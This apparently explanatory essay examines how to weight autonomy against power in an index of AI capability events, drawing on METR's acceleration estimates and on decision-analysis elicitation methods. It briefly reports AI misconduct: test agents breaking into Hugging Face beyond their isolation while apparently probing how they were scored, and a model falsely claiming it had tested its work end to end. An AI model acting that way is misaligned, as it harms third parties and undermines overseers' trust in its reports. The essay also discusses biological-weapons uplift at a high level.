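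METR's broader estimate is that capabilities on well-defined tasks were improving about twice as fast in October 2026 as between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, a very uncertain estimate, and is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause it. It also warns that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress in the earlier period may have been unusually slow. Both could make the acceleration look larger than it is.

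The estimate depends on which models METR includes. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi points out that Anthropic had earlier reported a figure of about 1.7, which rose to 1.9 when newer unreleased models were added. Someone looking only at public models could argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos Preview, and otherwise kept its old pace. Outsiders can't easily settle this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions as a way to avoid helping others go faster. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes him as accepting that they make METR's work harder to check.

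Other measures of research speed produce very different results. Anthropic employees using the company's most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express. METR treated these reports as very weak evidence because employees put little effort into their answers and one person's gain doesn't speed up a whole company by the same amount. In May, METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample and the framing of its questions.

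Counting code is more objective but requires assumptions about what the code is worth. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, argues that this doesn't amount to eight times as much research, because coding is only part of the job. He calculates that coding agents have still more than doubled each researcher's output if the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Some of his colleagues disagree.

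Controlled experiments avoid some of these problems, but they have found smaller effects and have other difficulties. METR (2026) reported in February that AI cut the time per task by an estimated 18% for open-source software developers who had taken part in an earlier study, with a confidence interval from a 38% cut to a 9% increase. For new recruits the estimated cut was 4%, and the interval again included zero. METR thinks the true gain could be much larger for the developers and tasks missing from the experiment. These figures measure how fast individuals finish tasks, which may not match the pace of a whole company. A scorer who fitted weights to one measure could therefore get quite different weights by using the other.

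Using METR's 1.9 as the outcome would also be partly circular. It comes from a benchmark index, so a scorer who derived autonomy scores from coding benchmarks would be using benchmark results to predict benchmark results. A good fit might then show only that coding benchmarks strongly influence the index. Counts of the products Anthropic ships or the discoveries its researchers make would be more independent outcomes, though harder to compare over time.

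Even a perfect measurement would so far be a single case from one company, and it would cover a period when autonomy may have contributed little. Anthropic's staff told METR that research was advancing mainly with AI as an assistant, and METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger part. Weights fitted to the past year could therefore underrate autonomy as it becomes more important.

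The choice of outcome could matter more than any of these errors. If the outcome is the speed of research at an AI company, a log with many events like B would push the fitted weight on power towards zero, because a cheaper industrial process barely speeds up that research. If the outcome were industrial output instead, the same events would raise that weight.

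## Whether autonomy should count for more than power

When there are too few outcomes to fit weights to, a scorer can still choose weights by considering the effects of gains in each domain. If a point of autonomy usually changes the world more than a point of power does, it should count for more in the total. On these grounds, the cases for favoring autonomy and for favoring power are equally serious. A scorer could also argue against any fixed multiplier, because the effect of a gain in one domain may depend on the level of the other.

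### Human labour and approval as the limit

The argument for autonomy has three premises:

1. How much AI does depends largely on how much time people have to direct it, check its work and approve its actions.
2. A more autonomous system needs less of that time.
3. Computing power is easier to add than people's time, so AI work can grow quickly once each system needs less attention.

If all three are true, a gain in autonomy multiplies everything a system can already do, while a gain in power improves only the work that people have time to direct. If each agent takes 20% of a supervisor's day, one supervisor can run five. At 10% the supervisor can run ten, and at 1% a hundred. Event A on the score sheet scores only 2 for power, but thousands of such software projects running at once could change a lot.

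METR gave an early version of this reasoning in March 2024, in an example protocol for testing how dangerous a model's autonomy is. The protocol covers harmful tasks that AI systems could carry out from start to finish "without humans being the bottleneck". The system needn't have goals of its own. If someone stole a model and ordered it to do damage, that would count, because the damage would no longer depend on how much work people put in.

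METR thought that a model with a time horizon below one hour was unlikely to pose more than a 0.1% risk of catastrophe through autonomous action. It did not consider general autonomy enough to cause a catastrophe, so evaluators would have to combine the autonomy score with a separate study of what an agent needs in order to do great harm. METR also conceded that a model could be very dangerous without reaching any of its thresholds, for example by being extraordinarily persuasive but bad at using computers. These claims make autonomy a necessary condition for one class of risk, which is a good reason to set a threshold for it but doesn't show that every point above the threshold deserves triple weight.

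When METR later announced its research on time horizons, it said that AI systems able to carry out month-long projects autonomously would bring "enormous stakes", in benefits as well as risks. But its *November 2025 progress report* (2025) described a new programme for assessing the risk of losing control of AI, which would draw on real-world impacts and information from companies as well as capability tests. METR was also studying how success on benchmarks translates into real-world impact, according to its *February 2026 progress report* (2026). It seems to treat autonomy scores as one input when judging the consequences of AI.

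METR has also supplied the best objection to the argument. In notes on the limits of its time horizons, METR (2026) says that doubling the horizon does not double the degree of automation. A system that needs half as many interventions will probably fail in more complicated ways, so each intervention will take longer. If ten interruptions of six minutes become five of ten minutes, the supervisor's time falls from 60 minutes to 50, instead of the expected 30.

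A supporter of autonomy can reply that the saving may come late and all at once. METR notes that some tasks are worth automating only if the system succeeds at least 98% of the time. Beyond that point, a firm might stop checking the work. The gains also come late in long tasks. If a system must get all 24 steps of a job right, raising its success rate per step from 70% to 80% lifts its chance of finishing from 0.02% to 0.5%, while raising the rate from 90% to 99% lifts that chance from 8% to 79%.

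For a job where one success in many attempts is enough, the early gains matter more. A system that succeeds 10% of the time has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 24 independent tries. In its protocol, METR accepts that going from 0% to 10% should count for more than going from 70% to 80%, but points out that most of its tasks are routine ones that an agent would have to chain together. The reply therefore preserves the importance of autonomy but gives up the constant multiplier, since a point is worth more in some parts of the scale than in others.

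### People directing powerful systems

One argument for giving power more weight is that organisations with plenty of staff gain more from it than from autonomy. A drug company or a state weapons programme can easily find people to direct an AI system and approve each step, but it often lacks knowledge or skill. A more powerful system can supply these even if it cannot work alone, while extra autonomy only saves the organisation some wages. METR's protocol names two dangers of this kind that its tests would miss: a model with superhuman ability in one narrow science that made new weapons possible, and a model whose advice let many more people create a pandemic.

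Companies already assess this sort of power separately. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5, published in June, uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, neither of which requires the model to act on its own. A model has "CB-1" capabilities if it can significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use known weapons. It has "CB-2" capabilities if it can substitute for the scarce experts a well-resourced team would need to develop new weapons.

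Anthropic treated Mythos 5 as having CB-1 capabilities but judged that it fell short of CB-2, though it called the second judgment "much less clear and obvious" than for earlier models. It said that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. It also concluded that the model did not seem close to replacing Anthropic's research scientists and engineers. In one case the model said it had tested its work from end to end when it hadn't. By Anthropic's account, then, Mythos 5 was near a threshold for the power it gave people but well short of one for working autonomously in their place. A tracker that tripled the weight on autonomy would have made the release look much less important than one that tripled the weight on power.

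The strongest evidence for CB-2 came from a defensive exercise. Anthropic paired six biologists with six people skilled in using language models, and gave each pair 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Three of the biologists specialized in plant disease. Two of the three pairs without a specialist produced better plans than every pair with one. Expert graders estimated that the plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

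The exercise had only six pairs, and all of them used Mythos 5, so it did not directly measure what the biologists would have done without it. Nobody tested the plans in a laboratory or a field. The results suggest that specialists lost their usual advantage when everyone had the model, but they do not measure how much anyone gained from using it.

The main objection to the argument for power is that advice may be much less useful in practice than it looks on paper. In a post about lessons from a biology trial, METR (2026) notes that in early 2025 OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. The trial tested whether such models could help beginners do the work by hand.

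In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading language models of mid-2025, with their safety filters off. Over eight weeks, the participants worked without guidance on five tasks that together model the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They used a harmless virus common in gene therapy. The main outcome was whether participants completed the three core tasks.

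| Result | With language models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the core sequence | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Completed the cell-culture task | 68.8% | 55.3% |

The success rate with language models was 0.79 times the rate without them, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62. So the models could have cut the success rate by about three-quarters, or they could have more than doubled it. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 40% and 19%, but so few people finished that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

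Other results were more favourable to the models. The group with models did better at 21 of the 22 steps tracked and finished the cell-culture task about six days sooner. In an unplanned analysis of all the tasks together, the researchers estimated that the models made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups still rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, probably because watching someone handle cells teaches more than reading about it.

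The trial is better evidence about how to score power than about how to weight it. A scorer who had read only the benchmark results might have given the mid-2025 models an 8, and the trial suggests this would have been too high for beginners in a laboratory. The score should be lowered rather than the weight, because reducing the weight on power would also mark down event B, where people used the process successfully. The trial doesn't support giving autonomy more weight either, since a chatbot that needed no supervision still couldn't have handled the cells.

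Someone defending the weight given to power can add that beginners were never the most important users. Anthropic's chemistry testers found that Mythos 5 helped more when the user had more expertise, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as a worst case for newer models. But Anthropic also found that the model's abilities declined quickly when users guided it poorly. If so, part of what a scorer records as the system's power comes from its users.

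### Why the exchange rate may not be fixed

Each argument depends on an assumption about how much human direction is available. The argument for autonomy treats it as scarce, and the argument for power treats it as plentiful. A simple formula, invented for the score sheet, covers both:

effect = power × (human direction + autonomy)

Human direction means the guidance that people would supply anyway, measured in points on the autonomy scale. One more point of autonomy raises the effect by the event's power score, and one more point of power raises it by the sum in the brackets. The table shows each event's effect at three levels of human direction, and the last two columns show how many points of power one point of autonomy is worth.

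| Event (autonomy, power) | Effect, direction 0 | Effect, direction 10 | Effect, direction 20 | Exchange rate, direction 0 | Exchange rate, direction 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (8, 2) | 16 | 36 | 56 | 0.25 | 0.11 |
| B (1, 8) | 8 | 88 | 168 | 8 | 0.73 |
| C (5, 6) | 30 | 90 | 150 | 1.2 | 0.40 |
| D (1, 2) | 2 | 22 | 42 | 2 | 0.18 |

With no human direction, a point of autonomy is worth eight points of power for event B and a quarter of a point for event A. The model in B has a lot of power but hardly ever acts alone, so more autonomy would change a lot. The agent in A is already autonomous but has little power. Counting autonomy three times as much as power is wrong for all four events. When human direction is 10, a point of autonomy is worth less than a point of power everywhere on the sheet. When it is above 11, event B overtakes event C.

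Nobody has tested this formula, and it gives the scorer one more number to choose. Shin looked for a similar reinforcing effect between two parts of an index of countries, but the data didn't support it. An opponent could fairly say that a complicated rule based on a guess is no better than a fixed multiplier, which is at least simple.

But the case against fixed multipliers rests only on the claim that autonomy is worth little in a system that can't do anything important, not on this particular formula. A weighted sum is inconsistent with that claim because it gives full credit for autonomy even when power is zero. A fixed multiplier could still work for a narrow range of events. If a tracker logged only agents scoring 4 to 6 for autonomy and 5 to 7 for power, the exchange rate with no human direction would stay between 0.83 and 1.75, so equal weights would be a tolerable approximation.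 The four events on the score sheet differ too much for that approximation to hold.

### A breach and a set of proofs

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI agents in a test of hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI found only on 20 July that its own agents were the likely attackers. METR found in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, although they were supposed to be isolated from one another.

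The breach fits the argument for autonomy in one respect. People couldn't withhold approval for something they didn't know was happening, and the company running the agents did not connect them with the attack for about a week. But the breach also depended on power, since equally unsupervised agents with poor hacking skills would have failed to break in. Skill alone would not have made the event serious either, because agents with the same skill could have been doing useful work for a security firm with the target's permission. The event was serious because the agents had both autonomy and power, and a sum that tripled the weight of either domain would misrepresent that. According to METR, the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored, so the breach also involved a failure to stay within the task, which neither domain measures.

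A mathematical case from October 2026 is harder to classify. OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by a model it had not released, many of them with proofs written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. OpenAI warned that the results without such proofs could contain errors. A theorem is equally true whether a person or the model chose the problem, so a scorer interested in mathematics has little reason to give extra credit for autonomy. But 722 manuscripts would take human referees a very long time to review, which is the kind of limit described in the argument for autonomy.

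The computer check relieves that limit, but only for results that have one. A scorer who attributed all the extra output to the model's autonomy would be crediting the model with another program's work. The power score is also uncertain, because a new theorem may change mathematics immediately but affect nothing else for decades, whereas a factory was waiting to use the result of Event B.

Some announcements claim gains in both autonomy and power. When it launched Mythos 5, Anthropic said that the model, with only high-level human input, had trained a smaller model that outperformed one recently published in *Science*. Anthropic had not yet published the work, so outsiders couldn't check how much input "high-level" covered. Different readings of that phrase could change an autonomy score by several points, and if autonomy had triple weight, that change would matter more than any plausible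 disagreement about power.

### Loss of control and misuse

The purpose of an index settles part of the disagreement because it determines how much human direction should count. In an index of loss of control, human direction should count for nothing, since the worry is what AI systems do when nobody is directing them. In the table above, the events rank C, A, B, D in the column with no human direction, so the powerful but dependent model in event B comes third.

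Autonomy is only part of that risk. Anthropic's description of the danger from misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues aims its developers didn't intend, includes a moderate ability to act alone, but also heavy reliance on the system, extensive access to sensitive assets and some capacity for subterfuge. Reliance and access depend on how people deploy a system, so the same model could be harmless in one company and dangerous in another. A tracker of loss of control might therefore do better to add a domain for access than to raise the multiplier on autonomy.

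For misuse, the answer depends on who the attacker is. A well-staffed state programme supplies its own direction, so the column with human direction at 20 applies, and event B ranks first there. A single attacker works alone, so agents that replace accomplices could matter as much as expert advice. METR's protocol covers that attacker too, since it counts harm that a person starts and an AI system finishes. Anyone building an index of misuse therefore has to specify the attacker before they can defend its weights.

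Any weighting of autonomy against power should also account for how harm grows with power. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters considered what would follow if a future repeat of the biology trial found that language models made beginners five times as successful. They associated that result with a doubled likelihood of an outbreak caused by people. The result is hypothetical, but the forecast suggests that a system with five times the effect in a laboratory may not bring five times the danger.

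### Spending weights and economic output

For economic output, there is a long-established way of choosing weights. A consumer price index combines price changes for very different goods by weighting each one by its share of household spending. Suppose a household spends £300 a month on rent, £150 on food and £50 on phones, which makes the weights 60%, 30% and 10%. If rents rise by 5%, food prices rise by 10% and phone prices fall by 20%, the index changes by:

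(0.6 × 5%) + (0.3 × 10%) − (0.1 × 20%) = 4%

A plain average of the three price changes would show a fall of 1.7%, although the household now needs £20 more to buy the same things. The spending weights are right for this purpose because they turn every price change into an amount of money, so nobody has to decide whether food is more important than phones.

A tracker could do the same with industries. Suppose the agents in event A cut costs by 20% in an industry with 2% of national spending. That saves 0.4% of national spending. If the new process in event B cuts costs by 40%, it saves 0.2% in an industry with 0.5% of national spending, or 0.8% in an industry with 2%. The calculation ranks the two events without weighting autonomy or power. Both matter only through the costs they reduce, and the size of the industry matters as much as either.

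Spending weights can't justify giving autonomy triple weight, because households and firms don't buy autonomy separately from the work it does. An economist could estimate a price for it by comparing what customers pay for supervised and unsupervised versions of the same service, but that price would apply only to that service. The weights also describe past spending. A product that didn't exist last year has no share, and when AI makes something very cheap, its share may shrink even as people use more of it.

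*The AI Transformation Gap Index (AITG)* (Barr, 2026) proposes a weighted index for investors that estimates how far a firm's use of AI falls short of the best its industry could achieve. Barr first calculates this ceiling for each of 22 industries from six dimensions. The share of work made up of cognitive tasks has a weight of 0.25. Machine-readable data and repeatable processes have 0.20 each, freedom from regulatory obstacles has 0.15, and the other two dimensions share the remaining 0.20.

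Barr combines the dimensions with a weighted geometric mean. Doubling an industry's score for cognitive tasks raises the base ceiling by about 19%, and doubling its score for repeatable processes raises it by about 15%. Where regulations forbid certain uses, a separate multiplier lowers the ceiling to 74% of its base value in healthcare services and 66% in the life sciences. Another multiplier raises ceilings as AI improves, and Barr cites the growth of METR's time horizons as one reason for including it.

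Parts of this scheme resemble a price index. The score for cognitive tasks, for example, draws on official statistics about the occupations in each industry. Barr instead treats the weights on the six dimensions as trade-offs, and gives extra weight to data and repeatable processes because they have delayed past projects. That explains why those weights are high, but not why they are 0.20 instead of 0.15 or 0.30. Barr also says that nobody has yet established whether different people would score the parts that rely on judgement the same way.

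Barr compared ten firms' 2021 scores with the changes in their profit margins over the following two years and found a rank correlation of 0.818. With only ten firms, a rough 95% interval is 0.4 to 0.95. Even a precise correlation would support the index as a whole more than its particular weights because, as Dawes showed, very different weights can produce similar rankings. Barr calls the result consistent with the index's predictions but not enough to show cause and effect.

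Autonomy has no separate weight in the index and affects it mainly through the timing of adoption. Barr models adoption in three waves and makes the third 30% less steep than the second, citing a 2024 evaluation in which agents showed limited autonomy. If agents have improved faster than that evaluation implied, the index could be adjusted by making a wave earlier or steeper. The value of the improvement would still depend on the firm. Barr found that the firms with the widest gaps between actual and possible use of AI did not offer the most value for their size, because missing data, weak organisation and delays held them back.

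An economic index would also be the wrong measure for someone worried about safety. A breach like the one at Hugging Face might take up a few weeks of the victim's engineers' time, which would barely register as a share of national spending, while a cheaper way to process invoices could have a large effect on the index.

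## How weights are obtained from people

A scorer who has no prices to use as weights, and too few past cases to estimate weights from, can ask people for them. Doing this in a structured way is called elicitation. Decision analysts developed elicitation methods to help organisations choose between options with different strengths, such as possible sites for a power plant. They usually combine scores with a weighted sum, so a tracker can use their questions almost unchanged. The choice of method matters because the same person can give quite different weights in answer to different questions.

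People also need a list of domains before they can weight them. Morton and Fasolo (2009), in *Behavioural decision theory for multi-criteria decision analysis*, describe experiments in which people named only about half as many objectives as they could recognise on a list. A panel that listed AI domains from memory might therefore leave out some that its members care about, in effect giving them a weight of zero.

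### Direct rating and dividing points

In direct rating, an interviewer asks a scorer how important each domain is on a scale from 0 to 100, then divides each answer by the sum of the answers. A scorer who gives autonomy 90 and power 60 gets weights of 60% and 40%, a ratio of 1.5 to 1. In a variant called SMART, which the psychologist Ward Edwards published in 1977, the scorer gives the least important domain 10 and rates the others as multiples of it. The same scorer would then give power 10 and autonomy 15.

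Dividing 100 points is similar, except that the scorer can't raise one domain without lowering another. This forces the scorer to prioritize, but adding a domain can change the ratios between the existing weights. For example, a scorer who gave autonomy 60 points and power 40 might take ten from each to add persuasion (how well a system changes people's minds). The ratio of autonomy to power would then rise from 1.5 to 1.67, even though the scorer's view of those two domains hasn't changed.

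Almost anyone can answer questions like these, even without knowing how much the events differ in each domain, but the weights should depend on those differences.

### Pairwise comparison

In the Analytic Hierarchy Process (AHP), which the mathematician Thomas Saaty developed, the scorer compares the domains two at a time and gives a whole number from 1 to 9 for how many times as important one is as the other. Three domains need three comparisons, and ten domains need 45.

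The extra comparisons can expose inconsistencies. Suppose a scorer says that autonomy is twice as important as power and that power is three times as important as persuasion. Autonomy should then be six times as important as persuasion, but the scorer says four. One way to reconcile the answers is to take the geometric mean of each domain's ratios to all three domains, including itself:

autonomy: ∛(1 × 2 × 4) = 2

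power: ∛(½ × 1 × 3) = 1.14

persuasion: ∛(¼ × ⅓ × 1) = 0.44

Dividing by the sum gives weights of 56% for autonomy, 32% for power and 12% for persuasion. An answer about persuasion has therefore changed the weight of autonomy from twice that of power to 1.75 times. It would be better to show the scorer the contradiction and ask which answer to change. Raising the four to six would keep autonomy at twice power, but a scorer who kept both answers about persuasion would have to lower autonomy to 1⅓ times power, the ratio at which events A and C tie on the score sheet.

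A scorer with only two domains makes one comparison, so its consistency can't be checked. The scale's limit of 9 can make consistent answers impossible. Someone who thinks autonomy is four times as important as power, and power four times as important as persuasion, would need to answer 16 when comparing autonomy with persuasion.

Scorers using the AHP can answer in words instead of numbers, but the words don't have fixed values. *On Attribute Weighting in Value Trees* (Pöyhönen, 1998) compared the standard scale, on which "strongly more important" means 5 to 1, with one on which it means 2.33 to 1. People chose the phrase about equally often on both scales, in 22% and 18% of answers. With two domains, the phrase would give the more important one a weight of 83% on the first scale and 70% on the second.

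### Trade-off questions

In Keeney and Raiffa's approach, the interviewer describes two imaginary events and adjusts one until the scorer thinks they matter equally. The interviewer does not use the word "importance".

Suppose the first event scores 1 for autonomy and 8 for power, like event B. The second scores 2 for power, and the interviewer varies its autonomy. The scorer thinks the second event is bigger when its autonomy is 8 and smaller when it is 3. After a few more questions, the interviewer finds that the scorer can't choose between the events when the second one's autonomy is 5.2. For this scorer, a gain of 4.2 points of autonomy makes up for a loss of 6 points of power, so a point of autonomy is worth 6 ÷ 4.2, or about 1.43 points of power.

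The answer is an exchange rate, so nobody has to interpret it. But the questions are tiring, and some of the imaginary events may make little sense. For example, it may be hard to picture an AI system with an autonomy score of exactly 5.2. Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt (1978), in *Are Importance Weights Sensitive to the Range of Alternatives in Multiattribute Utility*, describe such questions as sometimes complex, often hard to understand and seldom realistic.

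### Swing weighting on the score sheet

Swing weighting is easier to answer but still takes the ranges into account. It has four steps:

1. The scorer imagines an event with the lowest score in every domain. On the score sheet, that is 1 for autonomy and 2 for power, the same as event D.
2. The scorer decides which move from lowest to highest would matter more. Raising autonomy to 8 would turn D into event A, while raising power to 8 would turn it into event B.
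3. The scorer rates the bigger move at 100 and the other in proportion. Here the move in autonomy gets 100 and the move in power gets 60.
4. The interviewer divides each rating by the number of points in the move.

| Domain | Move | Rating | Points in the move | Weight per point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 1 to 8 | 100 | 7 | 14.3 |
| Power | 2 to 8 | 60 | 6 | 10 |

The multiplier for autonomy is therefore 14.3 ÷ 10 = 1.43, which matches the answer to the trade-off question. A scorer who skipped the last step would get 100 ÷ 60 = 1.67, which counts autonomy's wider range twice, because the scorer already allowed for it when rating the moves. The ratings can be used directly as weights only if the scorer first rescales the scores so that each domain runs from 0 for its lowest event to 1 for its highest.

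With a multiplier of 1.43, event A beats event C by 13.4 to 13.1. If the scorer had rated the move in power above about 64, C would have won. The mistaken multiplier gives A a larger lead, 15.3 to 14.3, and wrongly suggests that C would win only if the power rating passed 75. Few people could say with confidence whether one change in AI matters 60% or 65% as much as another, so this scorer shouldn't rely much on A's first place.

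The UK government's guidance, *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases*, describes swing weighting as the critical element of the analysis. The case for using it instead of direct rating rests largely on experiments that tested whether people notice the range of values on each criterion.

### Experiments on ranges

Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt asked 24 psychology students to evaluate five flats and five sites for a natural gas plant, each described by six attributes. The students used SMART to weight the attributes, with explicit instructions to take the attributes' ranges into account. The researchers then changed the range of one attribute in each problem and asked for new weights. For example, the number of break-ins a year near the flats ran from 0 to 20 in one version and from 0 to 15 in the other.

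Four students couldn't follow the instructions, which left 20 students and 40 revised weights. Only 48% of the weights moved in the right direction, and only one of the 40 was correct. Most of the required changes were small, so random variation could have hidden some sensitivity to the ranges.

A second experiment made the change much more obvious. The researchers told 69 students about three cars that differed only in fuel economy and how heavy they were. Fuel economy ranged from 10 to 30 miles per gallon and counted twice as much as the car's weight. The students then read that an invention had doubled every car's fuel economy, which also doubled the range. The ratio of the importance weights should have risen from 2:1 to 4:1, but 24 of the 34 students in one group said that it shouldn't change. Five gave exactly the right answer. The other 35 students read a version that told them to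 change the weights, and only seven moved them in the right direction. Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt suspected that this version's wording had confused the students.

Later work compared methods. Fischer (1995), in *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models*, ran two experiments and found that direct ratings ignored the range, while swing weights and trade-off answers responded to it, though less than they should. Monat (2009), in *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis*, gives Fischer's results on an index where 0 means no adjustment and 1 means the right adjustment:

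| Method | Sensitivity to the range |
|---|---|
| Direct rating | 0.12 |
| Swing weighting | 0.62 |
| Trade-off questions | 0.63 to 0.78 |

In a review of eight studies, Monat found that weights were mostly only weakly sensitive to attribute ranges. The average sensitivity in *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements* (von Nitzsch and Weber, 1993) was only 0.34. Trade-off questions come closest to adjusting weights correctly for range, but Fischer found that they also gave the most important attribute more weight than the other two methods did. It isn't clear which of the three methods gives that attribute the correct weight.

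Insensitivity to the range doesn't always affect the decision. In the experiment with flats and gas plants, the students' revised weights led to a different best option from the correct weights in only 3 of 40 cases. But it can, as in Monat's example of a car buyer who gives price a weight of 70% although the three cars cost $15,900, $16,000 and $16,100. If the buyer scores the cheapest car 10 and the most expensive 0, the cheapest wins easily, despite being no better than the others in any other respect. With weights that match the sensitivity of 0.62 that Fischer found for swing weighting, the cheapest car in Monat's example still scores slightly higher than the best-equipped one, by 5.07 to 4.94.

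### Monat's case for fixed scales

Unlike most decision analysts, Monat concludes that analysts should fix the scale rather than ask people to revise their weights. He thinks people have stable views about what matters and are reluctant to change them for each new set of options. The car buyer would choose the prices that deserve a 0 and a 10, perhaps from experience of other cars, so small differences in price would produce small differences in score. Monat argues that ordinary importance ratings are enough with such a scale.

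Fixed scales suit a tracker, which keeps adding events and would otherwise need new weights whenever the range changed. The score sheet already has fixed scales from 0 to 10. A scorer who described both ends of each scale could ask people once to compare a move from 0 to 10 in autonomy with the same move in power. However, car buyers have seen both cheap and expensive cars, but nobody has seen an AI system that deserves a 10 for power, so people would have to imagine one. If one person imagines a cure for most cancers and another imagines control of a country's armed forces, their weights will refer to different scales.

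Monat also questions using swing weights with fixed scales, because this seems to count the range twice. He is right if the scorer uses the ratings of 100 and 60 directly as weights for scores from 0 to 10. Dividing each rating by the number of points in its move removes the problem.

### Starting numbers and splitting

The numbers that an interviewer suggests can also affect the weights. Pöyhönen compared five methods in an experiment run over the internet and found that people tended to move up or down from the starting number in fairly even steps. Someone using SMART starts at 10 for the least important attribute, while someone using swing weighting starts at 100 for the most important. Pöyhönen's example of how one person might rate the same four attributes gives very different weights:

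| Attribute | SMART rating | SMART weight | Swing rating | Swing weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most important | 70 | 50% | 100 | 29% |
| Second | 40 | 29% | 90 | 26% |
| Third | 20 | 14% | 80 | 24% |
| Least important | 10 | 7% | 70 | 21% |

Both methods rank the attributes in the same order, but the top attribute counts seven times as much as the bottom one under SMART and only 1.4 times as much under swing weighting. Pöyhönen concludes that people mostly use the numbers to express a ranking. A rating of 60 for the move in power might therefore mean little more than "second". Raising it to 70, the next round number, would put event C first on the score sheet.

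Splitting a domain automatically increases its share under equal weights, but how a scorer divides the domains also matters when people choose the weights. In an experiment by Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt (1988), in *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*, people weighted three objectives described using three, four, five or six attributes. The objectives described in more detail got significantly more weight under several methods. The effect was somewhat smaller when the researchers inferred the weights from people's judgements of whole options.

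Pöyhönen's data show how large the effect can be. On average, participants gave objective A 53% and objective B 47% when they weighted the two directly. When they weighted two parts of A and four parts of B, B's parts added up to 64%, close to the 67% B would have had if they had weighted all six parts equally. But participants differed widely. One gave B 77% before the split and 79% after it.

Jacobi and Hobbs (2007), in *Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases*, suggest that splitting bias arises because people start from equal weights and adjust too little. Suppose a scorer thinks autonomy and power should get 50% each, but the form lists three kinds of autonomy and one of power. Equal weights on the four items would give autonomy 75%. If the scorer adjusts only halfway to 50%, autonomy gets 62.5%, or 1.67 times the weight of power.

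An interviewer can check for this bias by asking the scorer to weight autonomy as a whole, then its parts, and pointing out any difference. Pöyhönen found some evidence that people who understood the method were less biased, but the groups were small. Most of the other experiments used students who had no stake in the result and no chance to revise their answers, so a careful interviewer with a committed panel might get less biased weights.

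### Metaculus's indexes

Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, has used weights chosen by people to combine forecasts about AI into a single number. Each of its indexes addresses a vague question, such as how ready the world will be for AGI in 2030, on a scale from −100 to 100. The index's author picks more precise questions, decides whether a "yes" to each raises or lowers the index, and gives each question a weight for how informative it is. The index is the weighted average of the forecasts.

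For example, suppose an index has two questions, each scored from −100 for a certain "no" to 100 for a certain "yes". The first question, whether a law will require safety audits, has a weight of 3 and a forecast of 60%, which scores 20. The second, whether a public list of AI incidents will exist, has a weight of 1 and a forecast of 20%, which scores −60. The index is (3 × 20 − 60) ÷ 4 = 0. If the forecast for the law rose to 80%, the index would rise to 30, but if the forecast for the incident list rose by the same amount, to 40%, the index would rise only to 10.

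Metaculus chose the questions for its AGI readiness index at a workshop in November 2024 at The Curve, an AI conference. Participants imagined that AGI would arrive in 2030 and that they could ask an oracle three questions about the world just before then. They discussed the proposed questions, narrowed them to eight, and each divided ten points among those. Two questions tied for first place, one about a public list of safety incidents and the other about legislation that would make AI companies follow their own safety policies, accept outside audits and be transparent.

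Asking people what they would ask an oracle is a good way to find questions, but it can produce misleading weights. A participant who is almost sure that a law will pass might not ask about it, however important it is. The law's forecast probability, say 95%, already reflects that confidence. If the participant also gives the law few points, its passing hardly raises the index, even though it matters. These weights would suit an index meant to highlight surprises better than one meant to measure readiness.

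Metaculus said that authors could base an index's weights on a quantitative measure, such as the value of the information, or choose weights that were completely "vibes-based". It hoped that readers would disagree with the weights, and on the page for its *AGI Readiness Index* it asked them whether the weights were off. By July 2026 Metaculus listed three indexes: the readiness index, with eight questions; one on how quickly society is adopting AI, with 21; and one on threats to democracy in the United States, with 40. Two other planned indexes, on China's AI capabilities and on AI for the public good, weren't listed.

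Other AI indexes come with less explanation of their weights. *Beyond Compute* (Watson, 2025) proposes that regulators score AI systems from 0 to 10 on 13 dimensions and add up the weighted scores. Autonomy and agency have a weight of 11%, training compute 7%, and scaffolding and tool use 4%, but Watson doesn't say who chose these numbers or how. Value alignment and deceptiveness each have a weight of 8%. Taken literally, the scheme would give a system points both for sharing human values and for hiding its aims. Having to state a direction for each question, as Metaculus does, would have exposed the problem.

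### Combining several scorers

When several people's weights are combined by taking the arithmetic mean of their ratios, the result can depend on which domain is the numerator. Suppose one scorer counts autonomy three times as much as power and another counts it one-third as much. Their preferences are equally strong and opposite, so a neutral compromise should weight the domains equally. But the mean of 3 and ⅓ is 1.67, which favours autonomy. If the scorers had divided power by autonomy instead, their ratios would have been ⅓ and 3, and the same mean would have favoured power.

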